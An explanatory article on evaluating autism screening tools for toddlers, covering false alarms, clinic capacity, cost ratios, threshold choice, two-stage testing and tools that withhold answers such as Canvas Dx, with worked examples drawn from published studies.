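A follow-up interview lasting only minutes can resolve many false alarms. In *Adherence to screening and referral guidelines for autism spectrum disorder in toddlers*, Wallis, Guthrie and colleagues (2020) examined the Philadelphia records of 3,969 toddlers whose scores on the written M-CHAT called for this interview. Clinicians completed the interview for 1,660 of them, and 94% of those children no longer screened positive.

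The other 2,309 toddlers, four fifths of all the children whose visit ended with a positive result, never had the interview. Most would presumably have been cleared, although an interview can clear an autistic child too. The assumption that the next stage corrects false alarms with little effort holds when the checklist is used as its designers intended, but it held much less well in busy clinics.

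A false alarm takes far more professional time if it leads to a full assessment. Kurmashev and Karaieva cite a study of the UK's National Health Service in which the path to a diagnosis took 375 days on average and used 11.5 hours of professional time per child. In the first row of the table, each extra autistic child found brings two extra false alarms, so the service carries out three more assessments, which would take 34.5 hours at that rate. For repeated screening with the M-CHAT/F, the figure is about 68 hours. Both figures are probably too high, because an experienced clinician may need less time to see that a child is not autistic than to work through a doubtful case.

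False alarms can also harm families. The USPSTF lists anxiety among the potential harms of a positive screen, particularly when a staff shortage delays the confirming test. It also lists misdiagnosis, in which a false alarm is never corrected and the family may take on up to 40 hours of therapy a week. The panel considers these harms small, but it has little evidence for that view. Studies that measure how false alarms in autism screening affect families are hard to find. Papers tend to mention anxiety without quantifying it. For example, *Quantitative Checklist for Autism in Toddlers (Q-CHAT)* weighs anxiety against earlier diagnosis and better support for parents but gives no figure for it.

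### The case for specificity

A false alarm takes 11.5 hours of the health service's time. In an overloaded service, it also delays the assessment of someone else on the waiting list, who may be autistic. In a UK survey that Kurmashev and Karaieva cite, 17.9% of assessment services said they always met the national guideline. Referrals had risen by 115% between 2015 and 2019, while three quarters of services reported flat or falling funding.

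A more sensitive tool can lead to fewer diagnoses when a clinic has limited capacity. In a hypothetical district with 3,100 toddlers a year, 100 of them autistic, the clinic can assess 380 children a year. The example tool flags exactly 380 children, and the clinic diagnoses the 80 who are autistic. The district then switches to the tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, which flags 690 children, 90 of them autistic. If the clinic sees them in order of arrival, it diagnoses only about 50 autistic children that year, 30 fewer than before, even though the new tool flags ten more. The other 40 are still waiting at the end of the year, in a queue that holds nearly ten months of work and grows every year.

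When a clinic is full, the number of autistic children it diagnoses in a year is its capacity multiplied by the PPV of the tool that refers children to it. Sensitivity affects this number only through the PPV. The example tool is more sensitive than its rival and also has a higher PPV (21% against 17%), so a full clinic would diagnose more autistic children with it. But the usual way to raise sensitivity is to lower a tool's threshold, which normally lowers the PPV.

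Clinics can reduce the effect by seeing the children with the highest scores first. In the imagined district, if the two tools were one model at two thresholds, the 380 children with the highest scores would be the same ones as before, and the clinic would again diagnose 80. The extra 310 children would wait behind them. That avoids the harm, but the extra sensitivity leads to no more diagnoses until the clinic can see more children.

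Critics of universal screening can add that its benefit is unproven, while its demands on families and clinics are clear. The USPSTF withheld its recommendation based on the balance of benefits and harms, without considering the cost of providing the service. According to its statement, the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend population screening because it doubted that early diagnoses are stable, lacked data on the PPV and thought the evidence for treatment was weak. A 2024 update cited by Kurmashev and Karaieva still found the evidence on accuracy, stability and treatment inconclusive.

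*Cost-Effectiveness of Universal or High-Risk Screening Compared to Surveillance Monitoring* describes a Canadian simulation that follows children from birth to age six. Compared with surveillance alone, screening every child cost about $757,000 for each additional child diagnosed by 36 months, and screening only children at high risk cost about $42,000. SickKids, the hospital behind the research, concludes in *The real value for money of universal screening for autism spectrum disorder* that universal screening may be neither effective nor cost-effective for achieving earlier diagnosis and treatment. A simulation depends on its assumptions, and this one counts diagnoses by a certain age, not how the children fare later. Still, the details of the assumptions are unlikely to explain an eighteenfold difference. The difference also fits the break-even rule, since high-risk groups have a higher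 prevalence and fewer false alarms for each autistic child found.

These objections are strongest against screening everyone, or against accepting many false alarms to gain a few more points of sensitivity. They don't support using accuracy as the measure, because a service short of assessors has reason to care about its PPV and its queue, and accuracy doesn't measure either of them.

### False alarms that lead to another diagnosis

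Defenders of sensitive screening reply that "false alarm" is often an unfair term. They can point, for example, to a network of pediatric practices in Texas, where 530 toddlers failed at least one M-CHAT between 2014 and 2016. Kurmashev and Karaieva report that 18% later received an autism diagnosis and 59% another neurodevelopmental diagnosis. Judged by autism alone, 82% of the positive results were false alarms, including those for children who had another neurodevelopmental condition.

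Some children may have had both kinds of diagnosis, so the two percentages can't simply be added. If no child had both, 59 of every 82 false alarms involved another condition. If every autistic child also had a second diagnosis, 41 did. So between 50% and 72% of the children wrongly flagged for autism had another developmental problem. According to *Positive screen for autism often does not spur further evaluation* (Wetsman, 2019), these were mostly developmental delays and language disorders, and many of the children were offered treatment.

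Some false alarms lead to the discovery of another condition, which lowers the average cost of a false alarm. Suppose that half of all false alarms do so, and that the benefit of each discovery exactly offsets the cost of the assessment. The M-CHAT/F in Philadelphia then raises about three useless alarms, rather than six, for each autistic child it finds, and screening there breaks even at a cost ratio of 3.

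The reply has limits, however, because a full autism assessment is an expensive way to find out that a child with a language delay needs a speech therapist and perhaps a hearing test. General developmental screening, which US pediatric guidance already calls for, may also find such problems without the autism checklist. The USPSTF noted that nobody knew whether finding them early improves children's outcomes. The Texas checklist also flagged only about 3% of children. A tool that flagged 20% would include many children with milder signs or none, and the share of flagged children with another condition would probably be lower.

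### When a flag leads nowhere

In the Texas network, doctors referred 165 of the 530 flagged toddlers (31%) to a specialist. Wetsman reports that only 68 of those 165 children went to the appointment, or 13% of all the children flagged. If autistic children are referred and seen at the same rates as other flagged children, raising sensitivity by ten points would flag ten more of every hundred autistic children, of whom about three would be referred and about one would see a specialist.

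Some falsely flagged children are also never referred, which spares them an assessment, but their parents start to worry on the day of the result. Lost referrals therefore reduce the benefit of extra sensitivity by a larger proportion than they reduce the harm from false alarms. Suppose that this worry and an assessment each count as one unit of harm, and that a more sensitive tool raises two extra false alarms for each extra autistic child it flags. If every flagged child reaches a specialist, the tool is worth using when an earlier diagnosis is worth more than 4 units. That threshold rises to more than 8 at the Texas referral rate of 31%, and to about 17 if only 13% of flagged children reach a specialist. The units are invented, but with other values it would still be harder to justify extra sensitivity when fewer flagged children reach a specialist.

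A pediatrician who holds back a referral may be using sound judgment, and Wetsman notes that there are too few specialists to assess every child the M-CHAT flags. But some of the children whose referrals were held back were autistic. Consultant360's *Lack of Follow-Through on Referrals May Delay ASD Diagnoses in Children* reports that, in the same cohort, autistic children referred by the 24-month visit were diagnosed at 27 months on average, and those referred later at 43 months. That 16-month gap is larger than the gaps linked to screening results in Utah and Philadelphia, although children with more obvious signs probably made up more of the early group.

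False alarms may make doctors less willing to act on a positive result. Wallis and colleagues found that only 11% of 2,882 children who screened positive in Philadelphia were referred for an autism evaluation at that visit, compared with 48% of the 100 whose result was confirmed by a follow-up interview. Those 100 children may have shown clearer signs, and clinicians who complete the interview may be more diligent in general. But the difference would also be expected if doctors discount a result they know is usually wrong. If so, a tool that gained sensitivity by raising more false alarms could lose part of that gain because doctors would refer a smaller share of the children it flagged.

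Some families also stop after a positive result. In *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers*, the parents of 30 such children did not continue, and 28 of them said they did not believe their child had an autism-related problem. Practical help can prevent some of these losses. Kurmashev and Karaieva describe a trial in which staff guided families through the steps after a positive screen, and the share of children who received a diagnostic evaluation rose from 4% to 11%.

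### Estimates of the cost ratio

Using the break-even rule requires a value for the cost ratio. A short search found no study that obtained this value for autism screening from parents, clinicians or the public, or estimated it from data, though one may exist. The Canadian simulation puts a price on an earlier diagnosis but does not price a false alarm separately.

*Parent attitudes towards predictive testing for autism in the first year* reports interviews with parents about a possible test for infants, including which kind of wrong result they thought would cause more stress. Among parents with experience of autism, 19 of the 24 who were asked chose the false negative, as did 16 of 23 parents without it. This supports the view that a miss is worse, at least in the opinion of most of these parents, but they were judging an imagined test and considering only stress, not an assessor's lost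 hours or another child's longer wait.

Researchers who build prediction models have a standard way to account for how much more harmful a missed case is than a false alarm. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* uses an illustrative ratio, in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as performing an unnecessary procedure, and converts it into a threshold for action. *Ensemble Modeling of Multiple Physical Indicators to Dynamically Phenotype Autism Spectrum Disorder* applies the method to autism classifiers and reports results over a range of thresholds, which leaves the choice of ratio to the reader.

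Screening policies imply a ratio even when nobody states one. On the Philadelphia figures, a body that recommends repeating the M-CHAT/F is treating a missed child as at least five times as bad as a false alarm, if it counts every false alarm as a pure loss. A rough range is often enough for a decision. A health service that puts the ratio between 3 and 10 should prefer the example tool to its less sensitive rival, because that choice needs a ratio of only 2, and should turn down the tool that needs 30. Repeated screening needs a ratio of 5, which falls inside the range, so the service would have to narrow its estimate before deciding.

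## Setting the threshold that turns a score into a referral

The break-even rule compares two tools. A model that gives every child a score is in effect a different tool at each threshold, so a health service that has chosen a model must still choose a threshold. The cost ratio can guide this choice too.

### One model, many operating points

The table below describes an invented group of 3,100 children, 100 of them autistic. A model has given each child one of six scores. The scores are calibrated, meaning each score matches the share of children with that score who are autistic. For example, 20 of the 30 children who score 0.67 are autistic. The last four columns give the results of setting the threshold at each row's score and flagging every child at or above it.

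| Score | Autistic | Not autistic | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 99.7% | 10 | 97.1% |
| 0.40 | 20 | 30 | 40% | 98.7% | 40 | 96.8% |
| 0.20 | 20 | 80 | 60% | 96.0% | 120 | 94.8% |
| 0.10 | 20 | 180 | 80% | 90.0% | 300 | 89.7% |
| 0.04 | 15 | 360 | 95% | 78.0% | 660 | 78.5% |
| 0.002 | 5 | 2,340 | 100% | 0% | 3,000 | 3.2% |

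Lowering the threshold by one row also flags the children in that row, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. As the threshold drops, each additional autistic child flagged comes with more false alarms. Flagging the first 20 autistic children produces 10 false alarms, flagging the 20 who score 0.10 adds another 180, and flagging the last five adds 2,340. With its threshold at 0.10, this model is the example tool from earlier sections.

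The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots each threshold as a point, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the share of non-autistic children flagged (1 − specificity) on the horizontal axis. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the tool flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everyone. Random scores would give a straight diagonal between these corners, because the tool would flag the same share of autistic and non-autistic children at every threshold. The better a model ranks autistic above non-autistic children, the closer its curve comes to the top left corner.

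The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen autistic child scores higher than a randomly chosen non-autistic child, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 0.92 for the invented model. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a clinic will use only one.

The same trade-off between sensitivity and specificity exists without machine learning. Bone, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *Use of machine learning to improve autism screening and diagnostic instruments*, compared two existing scoring rules for the ADI-R, the long caregiver interview, on the same caregivers' answers. One rule had a sensitivity of 80.2% and a specificity of 73.3%, and the other had 90.3% and 55.3%. All the non-autistic people in the sample had other developmental or psychiatric disorders, which made them hard to tell apart from the autistic people and probably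 lowered both specificities.

### From the default of 0.5 to a threshold based on costs

Classification software usually flags a case at a default score of 0.5. With calibrated scores, this threshold gives the highest accuracy. A child who scores 0.4 has a 60% chance of not being autistic, so leaving that child unflagged is more likely to be right than wrong. Above 0.5, flagging is more likely to be right. In the invented group, a threshold of 0.5 flags only the 30 children in the top row. Accuracy is 97.1%, the best this model can reach, but the tool misses 80 of the 100 autistic children.

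The cost ratio leads to a different threshold. Let p be the probability that a particular child is autistic. Flagging the child causes a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(alarm). Not flagging the child causes a miss with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C(miss). Flagging is the cheaper choice when:

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(alarm)

Solving for p gives the threshold:

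threshold = C(alarm) / [C(alarm) + C(miss)] = 1 / (1 + cost ratio)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the software default. The next table applies other ratios to the invented group.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Autistic children found (of 100) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 60 | 120 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 80 | 300 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 95 | 660 |

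A service that puts the ratio between 3 and 10 could therefore have a sensitivity anywhere from 40% to 80%. That range of ratios was narrow enough to choose between some pairs of tools, but it is too wide to set a threshold.

Other branches of medicine use the same formula. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* gives it for prediction models in general, with heart disease as an example. One suggested threshold for starting statins is a risk of 0.075, which implies that misclassifying a person who will develop the disease is about 12 times as bad as misclassifying one who won't.

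Prevalence does not appear in the formula because a calibrated probability already reflects it. The formula therefore fails when the scores are not calibrated for the children the clinic sees. A model developed on a sample in which a third of the children are autistic usually gives scores too high for the general population. Rebalancing the training data also distorts the scores.

### Youden's J and the cost ratio it implies

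Many medical papers choose the threshold with the highest value of Youden's J, an index that the statistician W. J. Youden published in 1950:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 0 for a test that works no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On the ROC graph, it is the height of the curve above the diagonal. In the invented group, J rises from 0.20 at the top threshold to 0.70 at a threshold of 0.10 and 0.73 at 0.04, so this method gives a threshold of 0.04.

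Youden wrote that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". It looks like a neutral choice because the formula includes neither prevalence nor the relative harm of the two errors. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) describes the index similarly and warns that it is not intended for clinical screening.

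Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that the two errors count equally only when half the tested people have the condition. The expected-cost formula from the previous section makes this easy to check. If the cost ratio happens to equal (1 − π) / π, the formula becomes:

expected cost = (1 − π) × C(alarm) × (1 − J)

Choosing the threshold with the highest J amounts to assuming a cost ratio of (1 − π) / π, because that threshold has the lowest cost at that ratio. At a prevalence of 1 in 31, the ratio is 30, which corresponds to a threshold of 1/31. On a calibrated score, Youden's method always puts the threshold at the prevalence, so it flags every child who is more likely than average to be autistic.

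The ratio that J implies changes with the population, even though the harm of missing an autistic child does not. It would be 18 at the California site in the CDC's prevalence data and 102 in Laredo. If a health service used J to set separate thresholds for boys and girls, it would treat a missed boy as 19 times as bad as a false alarm and a missed girl as 69 times as bad. Smits makes a similar point about lung cancer, where an oncologist would hardly judge a missed tumor differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in one sex.

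Smits accepts that the index's heavy weight on missed cases may be what a health system wants when a condition is rare and a positive screen leads only to a doctor's appointment. But the weight should come from a judgment about how much each type of error matters. Smits adds that researchers who have not yet made that judgment do not need a threshold and can report the AUC.

### A floor under sensitivity

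Another common method is to set a minimum sensitivity and choose the highest threshold that reaches it. This applies the sensitivity-first rule directly, and designers don't have to estimate how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary referral.

In *Two-Stage Gamified Digital Assessment for Autism Spectrum Disorder Screening*, Jung, Ran and colleagues (2026) required a sensitivity of at least 95%. They tested a tablet game in South Korea with 6- to 18-year-olds. In the game's screening module, the child rates 52 statements about social behavior on a six-point scale. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, turns the ratings into a score. The screening comparison included 51 autistic and 95 neurotypical participants, and the AUC was 0.912.

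| | Threshold 0.500 | Threshold 0.200 |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic participants found (of 51) | 32 | 49 |
| Neurotypical participants flagged (of 95) | 3 | 39 |
| Sensitivity | 62.7% | 96.1% |
| Specificity | 96.8% | 58.9% |
| PPV at a prevalence of 1 in 31 | about 40% | about 7% |
| Accuracy at a prevalence of 1 in 31 | about 96% | about 60% |

Jung and colleagues judged the default threshold inadequate for screening and chose 0.200, because a later assessment can correct a false alarm but not a miss.

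In the study sample, where a third of the participants were autistic, the lower threshold found 17 more autistic participants and flagged 36 more of the others, or about two extra false alarms for each. Where 1 child in 31 is autistic, the same change would add 34 false alarms for each additional autistic child found. Among 3,100 such children, the tool at the lower threshold would find 96 of the 100 autistic children and wrongly flag about 1,230 others. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if missing an autistic child is at least 34 times as bad as a false alarm, a much more demanding condition than the sample's ratio of about two would suggest.

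The real figures would probably be worse, because the 95 comparison participants had no developmental condition, while an ordinary population includes children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and other conditions. On the game's total difficulty score, participants with ADHD averaged 3.15, closer to the autistic group's 3.51 than to the neurotypical group's 2.53. The autistic participants with a recorded IQ averaged 66, and nobody measured IQ in the neurotypical group, so the game may partly detect general cognitive difficulties. It is also uncertain whether the tool meets its own minimum sensitivity. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 86.8% to 99.5%, and one more missed participant would have lowered the result to 94.1%.

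Setting a minimum sensitivity, like using Youden's J, involves an unstated judgment about how much worse a missed child is than a false alarm. In the invented group, a sensitivity of 95% requires a threshold of 0.04, which makes sense only if a missed child is at least 24 times as bad as a false alarm. With a weaker model, the same minimum would imply a higher ratio, because gaining the last few points of sensitivity would produce more false alarms.

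*Multi-modular AI Approach to Streamline Autism Diagnosis in Young Children* (Abbas, Garberson and colleagues, 2020) compared an AI tool with older screeners at a sensitivity of 90%. Most of the researchers worked at the company behind the tool. The tool's specificity was 69 percentage points higher, so the older screeners must have wrongly flagged at least 69% of the non-autistic children at that sensitivity.

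### When no threshold is good enough

Changing the threshold moves a tool along its ROC curve but cannot improve the curve itself. *Transformer-based deep learning ensemble framework predicts autism spectrum disorder* (Dick, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2025) describes an Ontario model that used the health records of 707,274 mothers and children, including pregnancy data, newborn blood tests and hospital visits. About 1.55% of the children had an autism diagnosis by age five. The final model combined the votes of 62 neural networks and had an AUC of 0.696, which limits what any threshold can achieve.

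At its main threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 70.9% and a specificity of 56.9%. It flagged about 43% of all children, so flagging the same number at random would have caught about 43% of the autistic ones. The table compares this threshold with three stricter ones. The specificity and PPV in the table's first two rows are derived from the reported share of autistic children among the highest scores.

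| Children flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Break-even cost ratio, compared with no screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of scores | about 15% | 95% | 4.7% | about 20 |
| Top 10% of scores | about 25% | 90% | 3.9% | about 25 |
| Enough to catch half | 50% | 73.5% | 2.8% | 35 |
| Main threshold | 70.9% | 56.9% | 2.4% | 41 |

A service that considers a missed child 10 times as bad as a false alarm should not use this model at any of the four thresholds. Setting a minimum sensitivity would not help either. If the curve keeps flattening beyond the main threshold, as ROC curves normally do, reaching 95% sensitivity would mean flagging at least six in ten non-autistic children.

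The Israeli model built from developmental checkups is a fair comparison for the Ontario model because autism prevalence was 1.55% in both cohorts. At a specificity of 95%, the Israeli model identified 48.1% of autistic children, about three times the Ontario model's share. Developmental records evidently carry more information about autism than birth and hospital records do.

Dick and colleagues selected their final version by its sensitivity on a validation set. An otherwise similar version had a sensitivity of 68.1% and a specificity of 61.4%, compared with 72.3% and 58.0% for the selected version. The two AUCs were 0.709 and 0.711, so most of the gain in sensitivity came from moving along nearly the same ROC curve. Lowering the similar version's threshold would have achieved that part of the gain without another model.

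Poor diagnostic data may explain some of the weak ranking. The researchers identified autistic children from billing and hospital codes, a method that had found only half of the autistic children in an earlier validation. If many children counted as non-autistic were autistic, some apparent false alarms were correct.

### Choosing on some children and testing on others

A threshold usually performs better on the children used to choose it than on new ones, because it is fitted partly to chance features of the sample. Suppose a developer has scores for 41 autistic children and wants to catch at least 95% of them. That allows two misses, so the highest acceptable threshold is the third-lowest score, which belongs to a single child. A new autistic child's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 42 gaps around those 41 scores, and three of the gaps lie below the threshold. The expected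 miss rate is therefore 3/42, or about 7%, compared with 2/41, or about 5%, in the original sample. A tool that just meets the 95% floor in this sample should be expected to catch about 93% of new autistic children, even if they come from the same population.

Jung and colleagues guarded against this with nested cross-validation. They divided the 146 participants into five parts and held one back for testing. They used the other four, which contained about 41 autistic participants, to fit the model and choose the threshold, splitting those four parts again to select the model's settings. They repeated the procedure until each part had served as the test set, so no participant's data helped choose the threshold used to classify them. However, five separate choices would not normally give the same threshold, so the single reported value of 0.200 leaves some doubt about how strictly the published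 sensitivity follows this procedure.

The game's other module shows what happens without such care. It uses short stories to distinguish autism from social communication disorder, which involves similar communication difficulties but not the repetitive behavior. The researchers first picked the most informative stories using all the participants and obtained an AUC of 0.767. When they repeated the selection separately within each training set, the AUC fell to 0.62, which they regard as no better than chance. Choosing a threshold using all the participants can inflate results in the same way.

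In very small samples, the best threshold is unstable. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 43 home videos of young children at play, 12 of which showed autistic children. An AI model lists the behaviors it detects in a video, and a fixed formula adds up points for signs of autism, capping the points for social communication. A total of 1.5 or more counts as a positive screen. Over three runs, the system flagged 63.9% of the autistic children's videos, with a specificity of 94.6%.

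The researchers had chosen the cap and the cut-off using an earlier run on the same videos. To estimate how much this inflated the results, they set aside each video in turn, chose both values again from the other 42, and classified the one left out. Sensitivity fell modestly, to between 58% and 61%, and specificity was between 91% and 95%, depending on the selection rule. But when they used Youden's J to choose only the cut-off, it stayed at about 1.84 in one run and 1.5 in another, and in the remaining run it was either 1.84 or 0.33, depending on which video was left out. With 12 autistic children, one or two videos can change the threshold.

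A check of this kind can't replace a test on children from another clinic, since all 43 videos came from one site. If a new site wants a different balance between sensitivity and specificity, it can change the cut-off without running the AI model again, because the system saves its list of behaviors. Li and colleagues report that a cut-off of 1.8 lowers sensitivity to 61.1% and raises specificity to 97.8%. A lower cut-off could bring sensitivity to about 86%, while flagging 38% of the children without autism. No cut-off can correct for behavior that the AI model failed to record, and in three of the autistic children's videos it recorded almost no signs of autism in any run.

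### Adding a second test

A clinic can also give a second test to the children who screen positive and refer only those who test positive twice. The second test cannot raise sensitivity by itself, because it only removes children from the flagged group. But it removes false positives, so the clinic can use a lower threshold for the first test.

If the two tests make their errors independently, the first catches a share sens₁ of autistic children and the second confirms a share sens₂ of those. A false alarm survives only if both tests wrongly flag the same child. Therefore:

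- combined sensitivity = sens₁ × sens₂
- combined specificity = 1 − (1 − spec₁) × (1 − spec₂)

At a threshold of 0.04, the invented model flags 95 autistic children and 660 others. If all of them then take a second test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, about 86 autistic children and 66 false alarms remain. The model alone, at a threshold of 0.10, finds 80 autistic children and raises 300 false alarms. The two-stage version finds more autistic children and raises fewer false alarms, but the clinic has to give the second test to 755 children.

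The gain from lowering the threshold depends on a good second test. The story module in the Korean game had a sensitivity of 61% for autism. If a clinic lowered the first module's threshold but referred only participants whom both modules flagged, combined sensitivity would be about 59%, lower than the 62.7% that the first module achieved alone at the default threshold.

A clinic that wants higher sensitivity from two tests can refer children who are positive on either one. The formulas then swap roles:

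- combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − sens₁) × (1 − sens₂)
- combined specificity = spec₁ × spec₂

Two independent tests that each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would together reach 96% and 81%.

Real tests seldom make independent errors. A child with subtle signs is likely to pass both, and a parent who misunderstands a question on one form may misunderstand a similar question on another. When both tests tend to miss the same children, referring every child who is positive on either test gains less sensitivity than the formula predicts. When they tend to give false positives for the same children, requiring two positive results removes fewer false positives than it would if the errors were independent.

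Kurmashev and Karaieva describe an Australian cohort, Watch Me Grow, in which adding the M-CHAT-R/F to general developmental questionnaires did not significantly improve the identification of children likely to be autistic. If the M-CHAT-R/F and the general questionnaires made many of the same errors, that would explain the result, but the analysis covered only 165 children and could easily have missed a moderate gain.

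### Screening again at a later age

Repeating the same test is a special case of referring on either result. The Philadelphia figures for the M-CHAT/F suggest that errors on repeated screens can be far from independent. If a second screen made independent errors, sensitivity would rise from 38.8% to 62.5% and specificity would fall from 94.9% to 90.1%. With repeated screening, the reported sensitivity was 49.6% and the specificity was 93.7%. Sensitivity rose by less than half the predicted amount and specificity fell by much less than predicted, as would happen if many children got the same result twice. The comparison is rough, because children screened repeatedly may have differed from the rest.

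A later check can do better if it covers different signs. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Social Attention and Communication Surveillance–Revised With Preschool Tool*, Barbaro, Sadka and colleagues (2022) followed 13,511 children in Victoria, Australia. Trained nurses observed them at routine visits at around 12, 18 and 24 months and referred any child who behaved atypically on at least three of five key items. At 42 months, the nurses used a preschool version of the tool that adds repetitive and sensory behaviors, which are easier to see at that age.

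The early checks identified 270 of an estimated 439 autistic children, and the preschool check found about 152 more, raising sensitivity from 61.5% to 96.1%. False alarms became only slightly more common, with the PPV falling from 83% to 78%, and every child whom the team assessed and found not to be autistic had a developmental or language delay. Part of the gain in sensitivity probably came from changes in the children, since some signs of autism become clear only after the second birthday.

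The 96.1% sensitivity is less certain than the PPV. Only 62% of the children attended the 42-month check, so Barbaro and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how many of the absent children were autistic. Their own clinicians diagnosed 268 of the 439 children counted as autistic, and the other 171 came from outside diagnoses or statistical estimates. The total also leaves out any autistic children who passed every check and raised no concerns.

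The preschool check also found the 152 extra children late, although they would otherwise have been missed. The average age at a first positive result was 43 months in that check, compared with 21 months in the early checks. That was still about six months before the average age of diagnosis in Australia, which was 49 months.

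## Tools that may withhold an answer

A single threshold gives every child a positive or negative result, even those who score close to it. A tool with two thresholds gives a positive result above the upper one, a negative result below the lower one, and an indeterminate result in between. Machine-learning researchers call this abstention. It reduces mistakes among the children who get an answer, but somebody else has to assess the rest.

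### How two thresholds raise both measures

In the invented group of 3,100 children from the previous section, a single threshold of 0.10 gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose the tool now gives a positive result at 0.20 or more, a negative result below 0.04, and no answer in between.

| Result | Autistic | Not autistic |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60 | 120 |
| Indeterminate | 35 | 540 |
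| Negative | 5 | 2,340 |

Among the children with an answer, sensitivity is 60/65, or 92%, and specificity is 2,340/2,460, or 95%. No single threshold on this model reaches that pair of values. The model still ranks the children exactly as before, though. The improvement comes from leaving the middle group, where mistakes are most common, out of both calculations:

- sensitivity among answered = sens(upper) / [sens(upper) + 1 − sens(lower)]
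- specificity among answered = spec(lower) / [spec(lower) + 1 − spec(upper)]

Here sens(upper) is the sensitivity the tool would have if it used only the upper threshold, and the other terms are defined the same way.

The drawback is that 575 children, 35 of them autistic, get no answer. Only 60 of the 100 autistic children get a positive result, compared with 80 at the single threshold.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what the clinic does with the 575. If it refers them to the same specialists as the flagged children, the tool works like an ordinary screen with a threshold of 0.04, and if it sends them home, the threshold is effectively 0.20. The indeterminate category makes a difference only if it leads to something else, such as a second test, or if a positive result leads to a diagnosis rather than a referral.

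In that last case, a false alarm is a wrong diagnosis, which is worse than an unnecessary assessment. Let C(assess) be the cost of a full assessment that settles the question, and p the probability that the child is autistic. Withholding the answer is then the cheapest choice when:

C(assess) / C(miss) < p < 1 − C(assess) / C(alarm)

If missing an autistic child is 20 times as bad as an assessment, and a wrong diagnosis of autism is 10 times as bad, the tool should withhold an answer when the predicted probability of autism is between 0.05 and 0.90. This range should narrow as assessments become harder to get.

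### From a cut-off range to Canvas Dx

The main example of this design is Canvas Dx, made by the company Cognoa. Abbas, Garberson and colleagues, who all worked for or advised Cognoa, presented an early form of it in *Machine learning approach for early detection of autism* (2018). They replaced a model's single cut-off with a range that could leave up to 25% of children without an answer. They also trained a second model to predict which children the first would misclassify, but it did no better than the simple range.

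On the training records, withholding doubtful results raised the parent questionnaire's specificity from 75% to 94%, while sensitivity stayed at or near 100%. In a clinical study, specificity rose only from 57% to 67% and sensitivity from 68% to 70%. The training records came from long interviews by trained professionals, whereas parents in the clinical study answered short questions on their phones. Their answers were noisier, and withholding doubtful results did little to make up for that.

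In the version that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in 2021, trained analysts score two short home videos. A model built from many small decision trees then combines their scores with the caregiver's and clinician's answers. The FDA authorized the tool to help diagnose autism in children aged 18 to 72 months whose development already worries a parent or clinician, but not for use on its own.

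### The trial behind the authorization

*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial that Cognoa used to seek authorization. Cognoa staff were among the authors. The trial enrolled 711 children at 14 sites in six US states, but only 425 completed it, partly because the pandemic closed nine of the sites. A specialist examined each child without knowing the device's result, and a second specialist reviewed the case independently. If they disagreed, a third decided. The specialists diagnosed autism in 122 children.

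| Device result | Autistic | Another developmental or behavioral condition | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |
| **Total** | **122** | **263** | **40** | **425** |

The device gave no answer for 68% of the children. Among the rest, its sensitivity was 98.4% (63 of 64) and its specificity was 78.9% (56 of 71). Of all 122 autistic children, including those who got no answer, 63 (52%) received a positive result.

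Megerian and colleagues write that without the indeterminate option, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. Both figures count every unanswered child as a mistake, which no forced answer could produce. Classifying all 290 of these children as negative would give a sensitivity of 51.6% and a specificity of 95.0%, while classifying them all as positive would give 99.2% and 18.5%. A single threshold between these extremes would give intermediate values.

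The device also withheld answers in cases that specialists did not find difficult. It gave no answer for 26 of the 40 children who had no developmental condition, although specialists were "completely certain" about 95% of such children. Among the autistic children, specialists were completely certain about 71% of those the device flagged and 64% of those it gave no answer for, a difference that could easily be chance. Other conditions did seem to affect whether the device gave an answer, since three quarters of the children with ADHD got none.

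### Why the targets were predictive values

Before the trial, Cognoa and the FDA agreed on minimum values for the PPV (above 65%) and the NPV (above 85%). They set no target for sensitivity. The device exceeded both targets, with a PPV of 80.8% and an NPV of 98.3%. The lower ends of the confidence intervals, 70.3% and 90.6%, were also above the targets.

Predictive values suit a diagnostic aid because a clinician may diagnose autism after a positive result or stop investigating after a negative one, and so needs to know how often each is right. The main concern with a population screen is the autistic children it fails to flag, who usually go home without an assessment. The 58 autistic children who received no answer in the trial were not missed in this way, because an indeterminate result calls for further assessment, but they would be if a busy clinic took "indeterminate" as reassurance.

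The two targets, however, apply only to children who get an answer, so they set no minimum for how many autistic children the device finds. A device could meet both by answering only for the most obvious cases.

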